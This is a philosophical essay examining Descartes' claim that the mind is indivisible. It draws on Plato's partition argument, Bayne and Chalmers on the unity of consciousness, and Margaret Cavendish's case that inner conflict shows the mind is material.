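# Is the mind indivisible? Descartes' claim and the case for a divided self

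## What would it mean for a mind to have parts?

The French philosopher René Descartes held that the human mind has no parts, so it cannot be cut in two as a body can. In the *Sixth Meditation* (1641), he called the mind "utterly indivisible" and thought this difference alone was enough to show that mind and body are different things. Philosophers have disputed the claim since the seventeenth century. Psychologists, neuroscientists and economists have later disputed it too, often by arguing that a person is divided or contains several agents.

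Whether any of that bears on Descartes' claim depends on what a "part" is. The word has had quite different meanings in this dispute, and Descartes used it in a strict sense that comes from his account of what exists.

### Substance, mode and faculty

In *Principles of Philosophy* (1644), Descartes defines a substance as a thing that depends on nothing else for its existence. Strictly speaking, only God fits that definition, so he allows a looser sense for created things that need only God's help to exist. A stone is a substance in this looser sense. Its square shape and its motion are modes, meaning states of the stone. We can think of the shape without the motion and the motion without the shape, but we can't think of either without a stone that has it.

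Minds also have modes, which are states such as doubting something, remembering a face or wanting lunch. Descartes sorts these states into perceiving, which includes sensing and imagining, and willing, which includes desiring, asserting and doubting. A doubt without a mind that has it makes as little sense as a shape without an object that has it.

Parts differ from modes because a part could exist without the rest. Descartes counts two substances as "really distinct" when we can clearly understand one without the other, since God could then keep one in existence without the other. He applies this test within bodies too, so any portion of matter that we can mark off in thought is really distinct from the remainder. The left half of a loaf, for example, could exist without the right half. A mind with parts in this sense would contain pieces that could exist without one another. Variety alone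 does not meet this demanding standard, since a mind with ten thousand thoughts has ten thousand modes but may still be simple, meaning indivisible.

The most obvious candidates for parts of the mind were its faculties, its powers of willing, understanding, sensing and so on. Philosophers had argued about these long before Descartes. Most medieval thinkers, as Hasse (2014) recounts in *The soul's faculties*, gave the human soul a range of powers, from digestion and growth up to will and intellect. They disagreed about how many there were. Francisco Suárez, a Spanish theologian of the generation before Descartes, combined imagination, memory and two others into a single power. They also disagreed about what a power is, and several held that the powers are only different names for the soul as it acts in different ways. The Berlin research group Topoi, which surveyed such theories from the thirteenth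 century to the seventeenth, found that many followers of Aristotle described faculties as real things acting inside a human being, while their opponents denied that there was any such "network of inner agents".

Descartes sides with those who deny that faculties are parts of the mind. Naaman-Zauderer (2016), in *Faculty*, quotes his description of a faculty as "nothing but a potentiality" to show that he meant a capacity of one mind, not a separate piece of it. The will is the mind's ability to choose, much as fragility is a vase's tendency to break, and neither is a part of the thing that has it.

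The background to Descartes' claim is substance dualism, the doctrine that minds and bodies are two kinds of substance and that each can exist without the other. Each kind has one principal attribute, which everything else about it presupposes. For bodies this is extension in length, breadth and depth, and for minds it is thought. Descartes also held that the mind is closely united with the body. A sailor learns of damage to a ship by looking at it, whereas a person with an injured foot feels pain, and Descartes took pain, hunger and thirst to be confused modes of thinking that arise from this union. So a living human being, on his account, has at least two separable parts, and the claim of indivisibility covers only the mind. Dualism doesn't entail that claim, since someone could believe in immaterial minds and think that they had immaterial parts.

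### Three claims in one sentence

"The mind is one" can mean that the thinker is a simple thing, with no parts that could exist separately. It can mean that all of a person's experiences at a given time belong to one consciousness. Or it can mean that the person is one agent. People easily shift between these meanings, partly because all three ordinarily seem true of us.

Plato, as Hasse retells it, considered someone who desires a drink and also rejects it as harmful, and concluded that the soul has distinct parts. This inference has had opponents ever since. In a similar case, a woman at a party wants a glass of wine and also wants to stay sober. She reaches for the glass, stops, and asks for water.

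Suppose a woman deciding whether to drink some wine is entirely a machine, made of billions of cells that an engineer could in principle take apart. Then the thinker has parts. She may still be one agent, though, because she considers both the wine and the evening ahead of her and arrives at a single course of action.

Now suppose that she is a simple soul with a body. She might still want both things. Wanting the wine and wanting to stay sober would be two modes of one substance. Simplicity rules out separable pieces, but it doesn't obviously rule out conflicting states. (Naaman-Zauderer explains that Descartes himself instead placed such struggles between the soul and the body.) Suppose the conflict gets worse, and she drinks, pours the second glass down the sink, refills it, hides the bottle and goes looking for it. An observer might begin to doubt that only one agent is acting, although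 by hypothesis she has no parts.

The claim about consciousness is also independent. Whether she is a machine or a soul, she presumably feels the temptation and the resolve together. A company can pursue a plan for years, but hardly anyone thinks it has experiences, so something can arguably be a single agent without a consciousness of its own. We can also imagine a creature with a rich stream of experience and no aims, which would have one consciousness but not be an agent.

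### What holds experiences together

The claim about consciousness needs more care, because "unity" has many senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Unity of Consciousness* (2001) lists ten and says the list is incomplete. Three of them matter most for this dispute, and Tim Bayne and David Chalmers clearly define each in *What is the Unity of Consciousness?* (2003).

A subject is whatever has a thought, feeling or desire. Two experiences have subject unity when the same subject has them at the same time. For example, a driver waiting at a red light sees people crossing and hears a song on the radio. These experiences have subject unity simply because she has both at once.

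Phenomenal unity concerns how experiences feel. When someone looks at a red book while their shoulder hurts, there is something it is like to see the book and something it is like to feel the pain. The two experiences have phenomenal unity if there is also something it is like to have them together.

Two mental states have access unity when the conjunction of their contents is available for speech, reasoning and the deliberate control of action. For example, the person with the book can report the book and the pain together, and can put the book down to rest the shoulder.

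Bayne and Chalmers argue that phenomenal unity can hold when access unity fails. Their main evidence is an experiment published in 1960 by the psychologist George Sperling, who showed people three rows of four letters for a fraction of a second. After the letters had vanished, a tone signalled which row to report, and viewers got an average of 3.3 of its four letters right, whichever row was picked. Since they could not know in advance which row that would be, about ten of the twelve letters must have been available to them, one row at a time. Yet when Sperling asked for the whole display, they managed only 4.5 letters on average. Access unity failed because viewers could access any one row but not all three together. There is little reason to think that phenomenal unity failed too, because there was presumably something it was like to see the whole display at once, whether the letters looked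 sharp or hazy.

Bayne and Chalmers admit that the result has other readings. Perhaps the viewers briefly had the whole display in mind and the act of reporting destroyed it. But their point needs only a bottleneck, a channel too narrow for P and Q at once, and bottlenecks are ordinary in systems with limited resources. If they are right, evidence that a person cannot bring two pieces of information together does not by itself show that the person has two consciousnesses. We can also imagine access unity without phenomenal unity, in a philosopher's zombie, a creature that functions exactly as we do but feels nothing.

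Subject unity raises the question of what a subject is, even though a person's experiences are that person's by definition. Bayne and Chalmers defend the unity thesis, which says that, necessarily, all of a subject's conscious states at a time are phenomenally unified. They call it plausible but say they are not certain of it. Duindam (2020), in *On Bayne and Chalmers' Phenomenal Unity Thesis*, objects that the thesis is too vague to assess until someone says what a subject is, and that every plausible definition makes it trivially true. Bayne later proposed that a subject is an animal of some kind, such as a human being, but Duindam rejects this answer. The definition affects whether a subject can be divided. Some researchers believe that patients whose surgeons have cut the main connection between the halves of the brain have two separate streams of experience. If so, such a patient is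 one divided subject if each human being counts as a subject, but two undivided subjects if each stream does.

None of these three is quite the unity that Descartes had in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy links him with "unity as singularity", which a conscious state has when it contains no other conscious states as parts. The fit is slightly loose, because the definition is about states and Descartes was talking about the thing that has them. Philosophers disagree about whether conscious states have such parts. William James, the American psychologist and philosopher, thought that a person has only one experience at a time, with complicated content, whereas Bayne and others think that the one big experience contains smaller ones. On the face of it, either view could be true of a brain or a soul. It is a separate and hard question whether the wholeness of an experience shows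 that whatever has it is simple.

### What counts as an agent

In the broadest sense, an agent is any being that can act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes a narrower conception that has been standard since the work of Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson in the 1950s and 1960s. This conception ties agency to intentional action, and intentional action to reasons. In the simplest version, a reason consists of a goal and a belief about how to reach it. The woman at the party, for example, wants to stay sober and believes that drinking water will keep her sober. This conception is usually combined with a causal theory, which holds that her asking for water is an intentional action because such a desire and belief caused it in the right way.

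As a working definition, an agent is something that acts on its own aims, based on its own view of the world.

The definition sets a lower standard than we usually apply to persons. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that persons differ from other agents because they care about which of their desires move them. The woman may wish that she did not want the wine. A dog has aims and some view of its surroundings, but it probably has no preferences about its own desires. Some researchers set an even lower standard, crediting very simple organisms with a "minimal agency" that involves no inner representation of the world. By that standard, finding agents inside a person would not be very surprising.

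Philosophers also disagree about when anything has aims and a view of the world. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that it is right to credit a system with beliefs and desires when doing so successfully predicts its behaviour. Realists, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes them, also require the system to have the right internal states, with the right contents. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about the woman's behaviour and brain and still disagree about whether something inside her wants the wine.

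### Three things a "part" might be

The most modest kind of part is a component that does a job, as a pump does in a washing machine. It need not feel or want anything. A component would refute the claim that the thinker is simple if it belonged to the thinker and could exist without the rest. Descartes accepted that the body has parts, and he counted the brain as body. So a neuroscientist who finds a region that recognises faces has found a part of the mind only if the brain, or some of it, does the thinking. A box labelled "memory" in a psychologist's diagram may stand for a faculty, something the mind can do, rather than a piece that could exist separately. Components don't contradict the other two claims, because a person could have thousands of them and still have one consciousness and be one agent.

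A separate subject of experience, something within the person that has feelings or thoughts that the rest of the person lacks, would be a much stranger discovery. It would refute the claim that all of a person's experiences belong to one consciousness. It would not necessarily refute the claim that minds are simple, because two subjects in one person might each be simple. Descartes would then have been wrong that each of us has a single soul, but his view that souls are indivisible could still be true.

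Another kind of part is a sub-agent, a part of a person with aims, beliefs or choices of its own. There is reason to doubt that the woman's craving is one. In a related debate about whether a particular desire can play the role of the agent, the philosopher of action Alfred Mele points out that agents deliberate, decide and act, and that desires do none of these things. The craving has something like an aim, but it has no beliefs of its own about where the bottle is, and it affects what she does only through what she knows. It may not even have an aim in the full sense, since some of what we attribute to desires may come from drives, more basic mechanisms that represent nothing. A real sub-agent would need a goal and its own beliefs about how to reach it, and would have to use them together.

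If a mind contains sub-agents, it is harder to maintain that a person is one agent, but how much harder depends on how the sub-agents are arranged. Eight rowers are eight agents, but in a good race the crew behaves very much like one. Sub-agents that work against each other, such as a drinker and an abstainer who hide bottles from each other, pose a greater difficulty. Sub-agents need not be conscious, so a person who has them could still have a unified consciousness. Nor would they automatically refute the mind's simplicity, which again depends on whether one could exist without the other. If the drinker and the abstainer are only two patterns among the desires of a single thing, then in Descartes' terms they are modes of it, however well organised each may be.

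## How does Descartes argue that the mind is indivisible?

The argument takes up a single paragraph near the end of the *Sixth Meditation*. Descartes had already argued there that mind and body are distinct, and he offered indivisibility as a further reason that would be enough by itself. Its steps are roughly these:

1. Every body is by nature divisible, since I can divide in thought any extended thing that I can think of.
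2. When I consider myself only as a thinking thing, I can distinguish no parts in myself.
3. My faculties of willing, understanding and sensing are not parts, because one and the same mind does all three.
4. If I lost a foot or an arm, my mind would lose nothing.
5. So the mind is indivisible.
6. If one thing has a property that another lacks, they are different things.
7. So the mind is not a body.

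Descartes didn't state the sixth step, but it is hardly controversial. If one thing has a property that another lacks, they are different things. For example, if the burglar is left-handed and the butler isn't, then the butler isn't the burglar. Philosophers now call this principle Leibniz's Law.

Descartes' remarks about limbs and faculties address two ways the mind might seem to have parts. One is that it might be spread through the body, so that losing a foot would remove some of it. Descartes replied that an amputee's mind is as whole as before. He said the same of "any other part of the body", which taken literally includes the brain. That claim is much less obvious, because brain injuries can destroy memories and abilities. He could answer that the injured person has lost an instrument the mind uses, much as a pianist can't play a broken piano. But this answer assumes that the mind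 and the brain are different things, so it can't help prove that they are.

Descartes also denied that one part of the mind wills and another understands. He explained why in the *Sixth Objections and Replies* (1641), where he answered criticisms that the friar Marin Mersenne had collected from philosophers and theologians. Two descriptions can fit one thing, he wrote, through a unity of nature or a unity of composition. A rolling ball has a unity of nature, because we can see that whatever has a shape is also able to move, so a single thing is both round and rolling. An animal is bony and fleshy only through a unity of composition, because it has bones and also has flesh. Descartes thought understanding and willing belong together as shape and motion do. When a woman understands a contract and decides to sign it, the same thing understands and decides. Immanuel Kant later attacked the inference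 from this kind of unity to a thinker without parts. Inner conflict seems to be evidence against the unity itself, so Descartes gave his own account of such conflict in article 47 of *The Passions of the Soul*.

Many readers take Descartes to be arguing here that the mind is simple, although he never calls it "simple", as Rozemond (2016) points out in *Divisibility*. If "simple" just means "indivisible", the difference in wording matters little.

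### What this adds to the argument from clear ideas

His main argument for dualism comes a few pages earlier and applies his test for a real distinction. He has a clear and distinct idea of himself as a thinking thing that is not extended, and a distinct idea of body as an extended thing that does not think, so God could make his mind exist without his body.

The argument from indivisibility only compares the properties of mind and body, without mentioning God or whether either could exist without the other. This makes it easier to follow, but its conclusion is also weaker, because two things can differ without being separable, as a smile differs from a face but can't exist without one.

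The indivisibility argument adds that minds and bodies are different kinds of substance, not just distinct substances as two stones are. In the Synopsis, a summary at the front of the *Meditations*, Descartes wrote that we can conceive of half of any body, however small, but not of half a mind, and he concluded that their natures are "in a sense contrary".

A modern reader may doubt, with some reason, that the argument could stand alone, as Descartes thought it could. He looked for parts in himself only "in so far as" he was a thinking thing, and the idea of himself as nothing but a thinking thing comes from his main argument. To get from "I can distinguish no parts" to "there are no parts", he also relied on the rule that whatever we clearly and distinctly understand is true.

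### Indivisibility and immortality

Philosophers had long argued that the soul is immortal because it is indivisible. Things perish by coming apart, so a thing with no parts cannot perish, or at least not in that way. Descartes' account in the Synopsis is more complicated than this.

Descartes first claimed only that the decay of the body does not make the mind perish, since the two have such different natures. He thought this was enough to give people hope of another life. A full proof of immortality would depend on the whole of physics. It would have to show first that no substance can cease to exist unless God stops sustaining it, and then that body in general is a substance and so never perishes either. A human body, however, is only a certain arrangement of parts. It becomes a different thing when the shape of some of those parts changes, so it is easily destroyed. A mind is not an arrangement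 of anything, and Descartes held that it would still be the same mind even if all its thoughts, wishes and perceptions changed.

In this proof, matter is divisible but still lasts as long as God sustains it, so permanence can't come from having no parts. *Descartes and the Immortality of the Soul* defends a similar reading, in which Descartes used indivisibility to argue for dualism but based the soul's immortality on its being a substance.

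Indivisibility still matters to anyone who hopes to survive death. In the fifth set of *Objections to the Meditations and Descartes's Replies* (1641), the French philosopher Pierre Gassendi objected that the mind might be a very thin kind of matter spread through the solid body. At death it might disperse like smoke in the wind. All of its parts would still exist, but they would no longer form a mind, so having a soul made of indestructible parts would not be enough to survive death.

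Even if the soul is indivisible, God could still end its existence. Mersenne objected that God might have given the soul just enough existence to last until the body died. Descartes conceded that he could not conclusively disprove this, and replied only that we have no good reason to think that something as trivial as a rearrangement of the body's parts could annihilate a mind.

### Half a soul

Descartes returned to the subject in *The Passions of the Soul* (1649), the last work he published. In Article 30, he argued that the soul is joined to the whole body and not to one part more than another. He supported this partly by repeating that we cannot conceive of half a soul or a third of a soul, and added that we cannot conceive of a soul's size either. The soul, he wrote, does not shrink when the body loses a limb, but leaves altogether once the body's organs no longer hold together.

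The article is surprising because Descartes now described the body as one and "in a way indivisible", since its organs depend on one another so closely that removing any of them makes the whole defective. This need not contradict the claim that bodies are always divisible. If you saw a chair in half, both halves still exist, but neither is a chair. The body's unity likewise comes from the way its parts work together, whereas the soul, on his account, has no parts.

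It is hard to picture how something without size could be joined to an entire body. Gassendi argued that the mind must be extended whether it stretches from head to foot or sits in some small region of the brain. He could make no sense of the traditional reply, which Descartes accepted, that the soul is wholly in the whole body and wholly in each part. Descartes compared the soul to heaviness as he had imagined it when he was young, a quality spread through an entire object that could still exert all its force at the one point where a rope was attached. He no longer believed that bodies have such a quality, but he thought the comparison described the soul quite well.

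### One gland for two eyes

Descartes believed that the soul is joined to the whole body but acts directly on only one organ, the pineal gland, a small structure deep in the brain. In article 32, he points out that we have two eyes, two ears and two hands, and says that every other part of the brain is double as well. Yet we often have one simple thought about one object. He concluded that the two impressions from a pair of sense organs must join before they reach the soul, since otherwise they would present it with two objects. The gland was the only place he could find where they might join.

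In article 35, he gave the example of an animal coming towards us. Light from its body forms an image in each eye. The optic nerves carry these to the inner surface of the brain, where they form two more images. From there the "animal spirits", a fine and fast-moving fluid, carry the images to the gland, and matching points of the two images arrive at the same point on its surface. The gland then has a single image, which makes the soul see the animal.

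Nobody now thinks the pineal gland combines the two images, but the reasoning shows what kind of unity Descartes had in mind. He thought the body had to combine the images first, since a simple soul would not do so automatically. If the gland had failed to combine them, the soul would presumably have seen two animals, but it would still have been a single soul. So on his account, a person's perceptions could be badly coordinated without the mind having parts.

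### How the self can be both simple and composite

Descartes also wrote, in the same *Meditation*, that he was composed of body and mind. This seems to contradict the claim that he has no parts.

Descartes usually avoided the difficulty by specifying how he was considering himself. As a mind he had no parts, while as a human being he had a mind and a body. He likewise said that his parents did not make him insofar as he was a thinking thing, though his father did beget him in the ordinary sense. In a 1643 letter to Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia, who had asked how a soul could move a body, he wrote that everyone feels himself to be a single person with both thought and a body.

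Chamberlain (2020), in *What Am I?*, argues that this is not yet a solution. A woman can be paid as a surgeon and unpaid as a school governor without contradiction, but only because we can say what she is apart from the two roles, namely a woman with two jobs. Descartes likewise needs to say what the "I" is apart from the two ways of considering it. Chamberlain answers that a unified mental life makes the "I" one self, and that the "I" consists of whatever things together produce that life, so it is neither the mind nor the human being. For most of our experiences, such as pain and hunger, those things are a mind and a body.

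Chamberlain calls this a thorough reimagining of the Cartesian self, but Descartes never put it that way. A plainer reading is that "I" sometimes refers to the mind and sometimes to the whole human being, as "the school" can mean a building or the people in it. This reading leaves the indivisibility argument unchanged. On Chamberlain's reading, the mind is still simple, but the unity of the self comes from its experiences, so a simple mind would not by itself guarantee one self. On both readings, someone who loses a leg loses part of herself as a human being but no part of her mind.

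### Could there be parts that we fail to notice?

Perhaps the mind only seems to have no parts because introspection is too coarse to find them, just as water looks uniform because we can't see its molecules.

The theologian Antoine Arnauld had made a similar complaint about the main argument for dualism. He wrote that Descartes could not infer that only thought belonged to his essence just because he was aware of nothing else. Descartes admitted that there might be "much within me of which I am not yet aware". But he knew that he thought, and he held that this alone was enough for him to exist. He concluded that God could have made him without the unknown features, so they did not belong to the essence of his mind.

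This answer works fairly well against someone who thinks the mind has hidden features besides thinking, but less well against someone who thinks that thinking itself takes many parts working together. On that view, God could not remove the parts and leave the thinking, any more than God could remove the molecules and leave the water. Gassendi raised this sort of worry when he objected that Descartes was aware of the operation of thinking but not of the substance that does it, like a blind man who feels the sun's warmth and defines the sun as a thing that heats.

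Descartes replied that only people who can see can tell the blind man what his idea leaves out, and that Gassendi knew no more about minds than Descartes did. This was reasonable in 1641. It is less convincing now that neuroscientists can link particular kinds of thinking to particular brain events, although a Cartesian can still insist that they have found what thinking depends on, not what does the thinking.

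Descartes' best reply is that his argument rests on more than a failure to find parts. He thought he could see that the idea of half a mind makes no sense, just as we can see that there is no largest number. Ignorance of the mind's parts wouldn't explain this, since people who know nothing about molecules can still imagine half a glass of water. The two sides disagree about whether we really have this kind of insight into minds, and I don't see how either can settle it by looking inward again.

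Gassendi also thought the mind had parts, because we feel pain in a foot or a hand and form ideas of things with a left and a right side. He asked how something without parts could represent parts, or feel that pains come from different places. Descartes answered that a mind can understand parts without having them, since otherwise a mind that understood the size of the earth would have to be that big. He was surely right, just as a sentence about an elephant does not need to be large.

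### Does "divisible" mean the same thing for minds and bodies?

Descartes' argument fails if bodies are divisible in one sense and minds are indivisible in another. Feser (2015) reports that the philosopher Dale Jacquette took Descartes to mean that bodies can be divided into parts of the same kind, as half a stone is still a stone, while a mind cannot be divided into two minds. But Feser raises an obvious difficulty: half a human body is not a human body, and half a car is not a car.

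A Cartesian can fall back on the more general claim that half a human body is still a body, because it is still extended, and Descartes requires nothing more of a body. This saves the premise that bodies are divisible. It does less to support the contrast with minds, because the most promising physical candidate for a mind is a living brain or a living human being, rather than just any matter, and these have the kind of unity that Descartes described in article 30. If we cannot conceive of half a mind, perhaps that is only for the same reason that we cannot conceive of half a working clock telling half the time.

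Descartes would have to answer that a clock is divisible because its pieces survive when we take it apart, even if they no longer tell the time. A brain is also divisible in this strict sense. To use the word consistently, he must then show that a mind has no such pieces. It is not enough that "half a mind" sounds odd, because a thing can be made of separable pieces even if none of them is a smaller version of the whole.

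### Could thinking be something that a body does?

Even if Descartes is right that nobody can divide a mind, it may still not be a separate thing, because bodies also have many features that nobody can divide. You can cut a spinning top in half, but you cannot cut its spinning into separate pieces. If the mind is to the brain as the spinning is to the top, then it is indivisible and is not a body, as Descartes concluded, but it is not an immaterial substance either.

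Mersenne's circle asked Descartes in the Second Objections why thought could not be a motion of the body. As Garber recounts, they evidently found his answer unsatisfying, because they raised the question again in the Sixth. Some said they had read the *Meditations* seven times and were still not convinced. They asked how he could know that God had not given certain bodies the power to doubt and think.

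Descartes' physiology made the question harder to avoid. He held that animals have no minds, and that human bodies work on the same principles. We blink when a friend pretends to strike us, even if we know he is joking, and Descartes took this as proof that the body can act without the soul. Hatfield, in *The Passions of the soul and Descartes's machine psychology* (2007), argues that Descartes' mechanical explanations went well beyond such reflexes. A body with an empty stomach could start roaming about, ready to detect and seize food, through mechanisms alone. Mersenne's correspondents warned that if apes, dogs and elephants can do everything mechanically, people will say the same of human beings. Descartes replied that we constantly experience our own thinking, so we cannot conclude that we don't think. That is true, but it leaves open whether the bodily machine does the thinking.

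Descartes had a better reply, based on the difference between a substance and a mode. If thinking were a mode of a body, as spinning is a mode of a top, we could not understand it without a body. But Descartes argued that in the *Second Meditation* he had understood himself as a thinking thing while supposing that there were no bodies. Mersenne and his friends wanted a rule for telling when such a separation in thought is genuine, since we can also think of God's greatness without thinking of God's justice. Descartes told them to think of both things at once. We then see that God's greatness and justice could not exist without each other, whereas mind and body, he said, still appear distinct.

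Descartes also challenged his opponents to explain their view. He wrote that Gassendi could understand that a mind thinks and that thin matter is extended, but did not understand how one thing could both think and be extended, and only wanted to believe it. This may be a fair description of physics in 1641, but it does not show that nobody could ever understand how this is possible. Someone who knows no chemistry may be equally unable to see how a liquid could be made of two gases.

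Another of his replies is weaker. He wrote that even if God gave some bodies the power of thought, God could take it away again, so the power would still be really distinct from those bodies. But God could also stop a top from spinning, and that wouldn't show that the motion can exist without the top. To prove that the mind is a substance, Descartes needed to show that it can exist without the body.

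Nobody can cut a mind in half, but we can't tell from this whether the mind is a thing or something that a thing does. To settle that, Descartes had to go back to his main argument, in which he claims to understand clearly a mind that exists without a body.

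## Does inner conflict show that the mind has parts?

Plato divided the soul because a thirsty man can refuse to drink, and many later thinkers who divided the mind, including Freud, also started from inner conflict. In Book IV of the *Republic* (Paul Shorey's translation, 1930), Plato bases the argument on the principle that nothing can do or undergo opposites at the same time, in the same respect and in relation to the same thing. A man who stands still while waving his arms doesn't break this rule, because one part of him is at rest and another is moving. Nor does an archer who pushes the bow away and pulls it closer at once, because he uses a different hand for each.

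Plato then applies the principle to thirst. Thirst draws the soul towards drink, so if something holds the thirsty man back, it must be different from whatever in him is thirsty. Plato calls the part that thirsts "appetite" and the part that calculates "reason". He adds a third part, "spirit", because of a story about Leontius. Leontius saw some corpses near the place of execution outside Athens and wanted to look, but was also disgusted. He covered his head for a while, then ran up to the bodies and angrily told his eyes to enjoy the sight. Plato concludes that anger can fight desire. He thinks anger also differs from reason, since small children get angry before they can reason.

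Plato says that thirst is simply for drink, not for good drink or hot drink. This answers the objection that people only ever want good drink, so a man who thinks the water will harm him doesn't really want it. Duncombe, in *The Role of Relatives in Plato's Partition Argument*, discusses this objection and the opposite worry, that the argument produces too many parts. Suppose a man is cold and wants a hot drink, but dislikes sweet ones, and someone hands him hot, sweet tea. His appetite seems both to want the tea and to reject it. By Plato's principle, the appetite would then have parts of its own, and we could presumably go on dividing it forever. Duncombe replies that thirst and its opposite are both only for drink, so the argument can't be repeated for kinds of drink. Other interpreters count only special conflicts as evidence of separate parts, such as wanting meat and being disgusted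 by that desire. On either view, the man with the tea doesn't have a divided appetite.

Even if Plato's argument works, his parts may not be parts in Descartes' sense. Plato mentions a top that spins on the spot, which is at rest with respect to its axis and in motion with respect to its circumference. The axis can't be removed from the top. If reason and appetite differ only as these two aspects do, the soul has no separable pieces. Scholars disagree about whether Plato meant parts or aspects, but he didn't think that dividing the soul made it material.

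### Descartes' answer: the soul against the body

Descartes denied that the soul fights itself. In article 47 of the *Passions*, he wrote that each of us has only one soul, which has no different parts. The same soul both senses and reasons, and all its appetites are volitions, or acts of will. He thought people imagine that the soul plays several conflicting roles because they attribute to it things that the body does.

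Descartes located inner conflict at the pineal gland. When a thirsty man refuses a drink, the animal spirits push the gland in a way that causes a desire to drink, while his volition to abstain pushes it the other way. The stronger push cancels the effect of the weaker. Descartes thought such a struggle arises only when the spirits move the gland in a way that causes a passion or the bodily movements that accompany it. The spirits also move the gland when they merely present an object to the soul, such as the cup on the table. This may distract the man, but it doesn't influence his will.

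The soul can't switch off an unwanted desire because, as Descartes explains in articles 45 and 46, the will has no direct power over the passions. A frightened soldier can't become brave by deciding to be. He has to think about reasons for courage, such as the shame of running away. Meanwhile, the disturbance in his heart and blood keeps him feeling afraid, much as he would still hear thunder however hard he tried to ignore it. Until the disturbance dies down, the most the will can do is refuse to act on the fear, for example by stopping his legs from running.

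This is also how Descartes explains why the soul seems divided. As the soldier searches for encouraging thoughts, one may briefly redirect the spirits. The next may not, and the spirits then return to their old course because his nerves, heart and blood have not yet changed. The soldier wants to run, then doesn't, then does again, so quickly that he feels pushed both ways "almost at the very same time". He then imagines that his soul contains two powers, when it is a single soul that keeps changing direction.

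In article 48, Descartes says that the weakest souls are in the worst state. Fear makes death seem the greatest evil, while ambition makes dishonour seem even worse. Because the will obeys each in turn, it is "continually opposed to itself", but its contrary acts are not simultaneous.

Descartes also rejected the traditional division of the soul's sensitive part into an appetite for desiring and an appetite for anger, which resembles Plato's division between appetite and spirit. In article 68 he argued that the division means only that the soul has two powers. Since the soul also has the powers to wonder, love and hope, he saw no reason to single out those two.

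### Is every struggle a rapid alternation?

Some inner conflicts look like alternation. It can be quick, as when a man opens the fridge, closes it and opens it again, or slow, as when someone swears off cake in the morning and wants it at night because it is now within reach. These cases are no problem for Descartes, because one thing can have contrary states at different times.

A patient who keeps still while a dentist drills her tooth seems to want to pull away and to be determined to keep still, both at the same time. Descartes' account suggests that this is possible, since he says that a passion stays present to the mind while the will refuses to act on it. He can reply that this conflict doesn't divide the soul, because fear is something the soul undergoes and resolve is something it does. A single person can undergo one thing while doing another, as a woman does when she feels the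 wind against her and keeps walking.

This reply is harder to reconcile with Descartes' claim that all the soul's appetites are volitions. If the desire to drink and the refusal are both acts of will, the conflict seems to be back inside the soul. Ferdinand Alquié raised this objection, and Nonomura (野々村, 2013) tries to answer it in *魂の内的葛藤について* ("On the soul's inner conflict"). The animal spirits prompt the will but never force it, and the soul experiences this movement of its own will as something that happens to it and opposes its reasoned decision. According to Nonomura, Descartes denies only that there are two powers in the soul, and accepts that it can feel as though there were.

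This explains quite well why temptation can feel foreign, but it doesn't remove the difficulty. Nonomura considers a patient with dropsy, a disease in which thirst persists even though drinking is harmful. On this reading, the wish to drink and the wish to refrain are both acts of the patient's will. Descartes must say either that they alternate or that a soul without parts can have both at once. He describes a mechanism that could make them alternate, but gives no evidence that every struggle works this way.

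The same inner conflict can also be divided in more than one way, so it doesn't establish where the boundary lies. Plato quotes a line of Homer in which Odysseus strikes his breast and rebukes his heart, and takes it to show that reason and anger are different things in the soul. In a note to his translation, Shorey points out that Plato used the same line in another dialogue, the *Phaedo*, to show that the soul as a whole is different from the passions, which he there assigned to the body. This second reading is close to Descartes' view.

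### Cavendish's argument for a material mind

Margaret Cavendish (1623–1673), an English philosopher and Duchess of Newcastle, thought that conflict within the mind was real and proved that the mind was material. She may have had Descartes in mind. In 1655 she wrote that she had read little of his work except his book on the passions. *The Duchess of Disunity* (Chamberlain 2024) explains that she believed all of nature is material, with three kinds of matter blended throughout it. Rational matter sets goals, like the architect of a house. Sensitive matter carries out the work, like the builders, and inanimate matter is like the materials they use. On this view, a human mind is a person's share of rational matter.

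Cavendish discusses a man who wants to get drunk and also wants to be temperate. She counted the appetite for wine as sensitive and the desire for temperance as rational, so this conflict shows at most that the man has parts. Descartes could agree, since he thought that a human being consists of a mind and a body. To prove anything about the mind itself, Cavendish needed a case in which reason conflicts with reason. Chamberlain reconstructs her argument roughly as follows:

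1. Passions such as love and hate belong to the mind, or reason.
2. People sometimes love and hate the same person at the same time.
3. Loving and hating the same person are contraries.
4. If something has contrary states at the same time, it has parts.
5. So the mind has parts.
6. Whatever has parts is material.
7. So the mind is material.

The first premise sounds odd, because we often contrast passion with reason. Chamberlain defends it by pointing out that we love and hate people for reasons. A man may love a woman for her wit, and love her less when he learns that she gets her jokes from her sister. But he can't argue himself out of being hungry. Some passions, such as a fear of harmless spiders, don't respond to reasons, but Cavendish needs only a few that do.

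The sixth premise looks easier to reject, because Plato gave the soul parts without making it material. Chamberlain replies that by "parts" Cavendish meant only distinct subjects, so that one thing has the love and another has the hate. A painting can be red and green at the same time because one area is red and another is green. Cavendish thought that only material things contain several subjects like this, and that an immaterial mind would have to be a single subject of all its states. She wouldn't even allow such a mind to have several faculties, because she thought that would make it too much like God, who has many attributes.

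Chamberlain argues that Descartes agreed with Cavendish that an immaterial soul is a single subject. He held that the soul has no parts and so does not fight itself. Both philosophers therefore accept that if the mind really conflicts with itself, it is material. Cavendish thinks the mind does conflict with itself and concludes that it is material, whereas Descartes thinks it is immaterial and concludes that it does not.

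Cavendish can appeal to what inner conflict feels like, and her explanation is simpler because she doesn't have to explain that feeling away. Descartes had argued separately in the *Meditations* that the mind is immaterial. But if he denies inner conflict because the mind has no parts, he can't also use the absence of conflict as evidence that it has no parts.

### Loving and hating for different reasons

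In 1663, Cavendish wrote that a man can love a woman for her beauty or wit and dislike her bad qualities, but can't love and hate "the Person of a Woman" at once. Three years later she wrote that people can love and hate the same person "for several things". Chamberlain thinks she believed throughout that we can love and hate someone at the same time, but only in different respects.

A man who both loves and hates a woman may not have contrary attitudes. Plato's principle rules out opposites only in the same respect, so if he loves her wit and hates her cruelty, he may be no more divided than someone who loves jazz and hates coriander. Chamberlain replies that the man's feelings are about the woman herself, not just her qualities. He can go to a jazz club and avoid coriander, but he can't spend time with the witty woman and avoid the cruel one, because they are the same person. His love inclines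 him to see her, while his hate inclines him to stay away.

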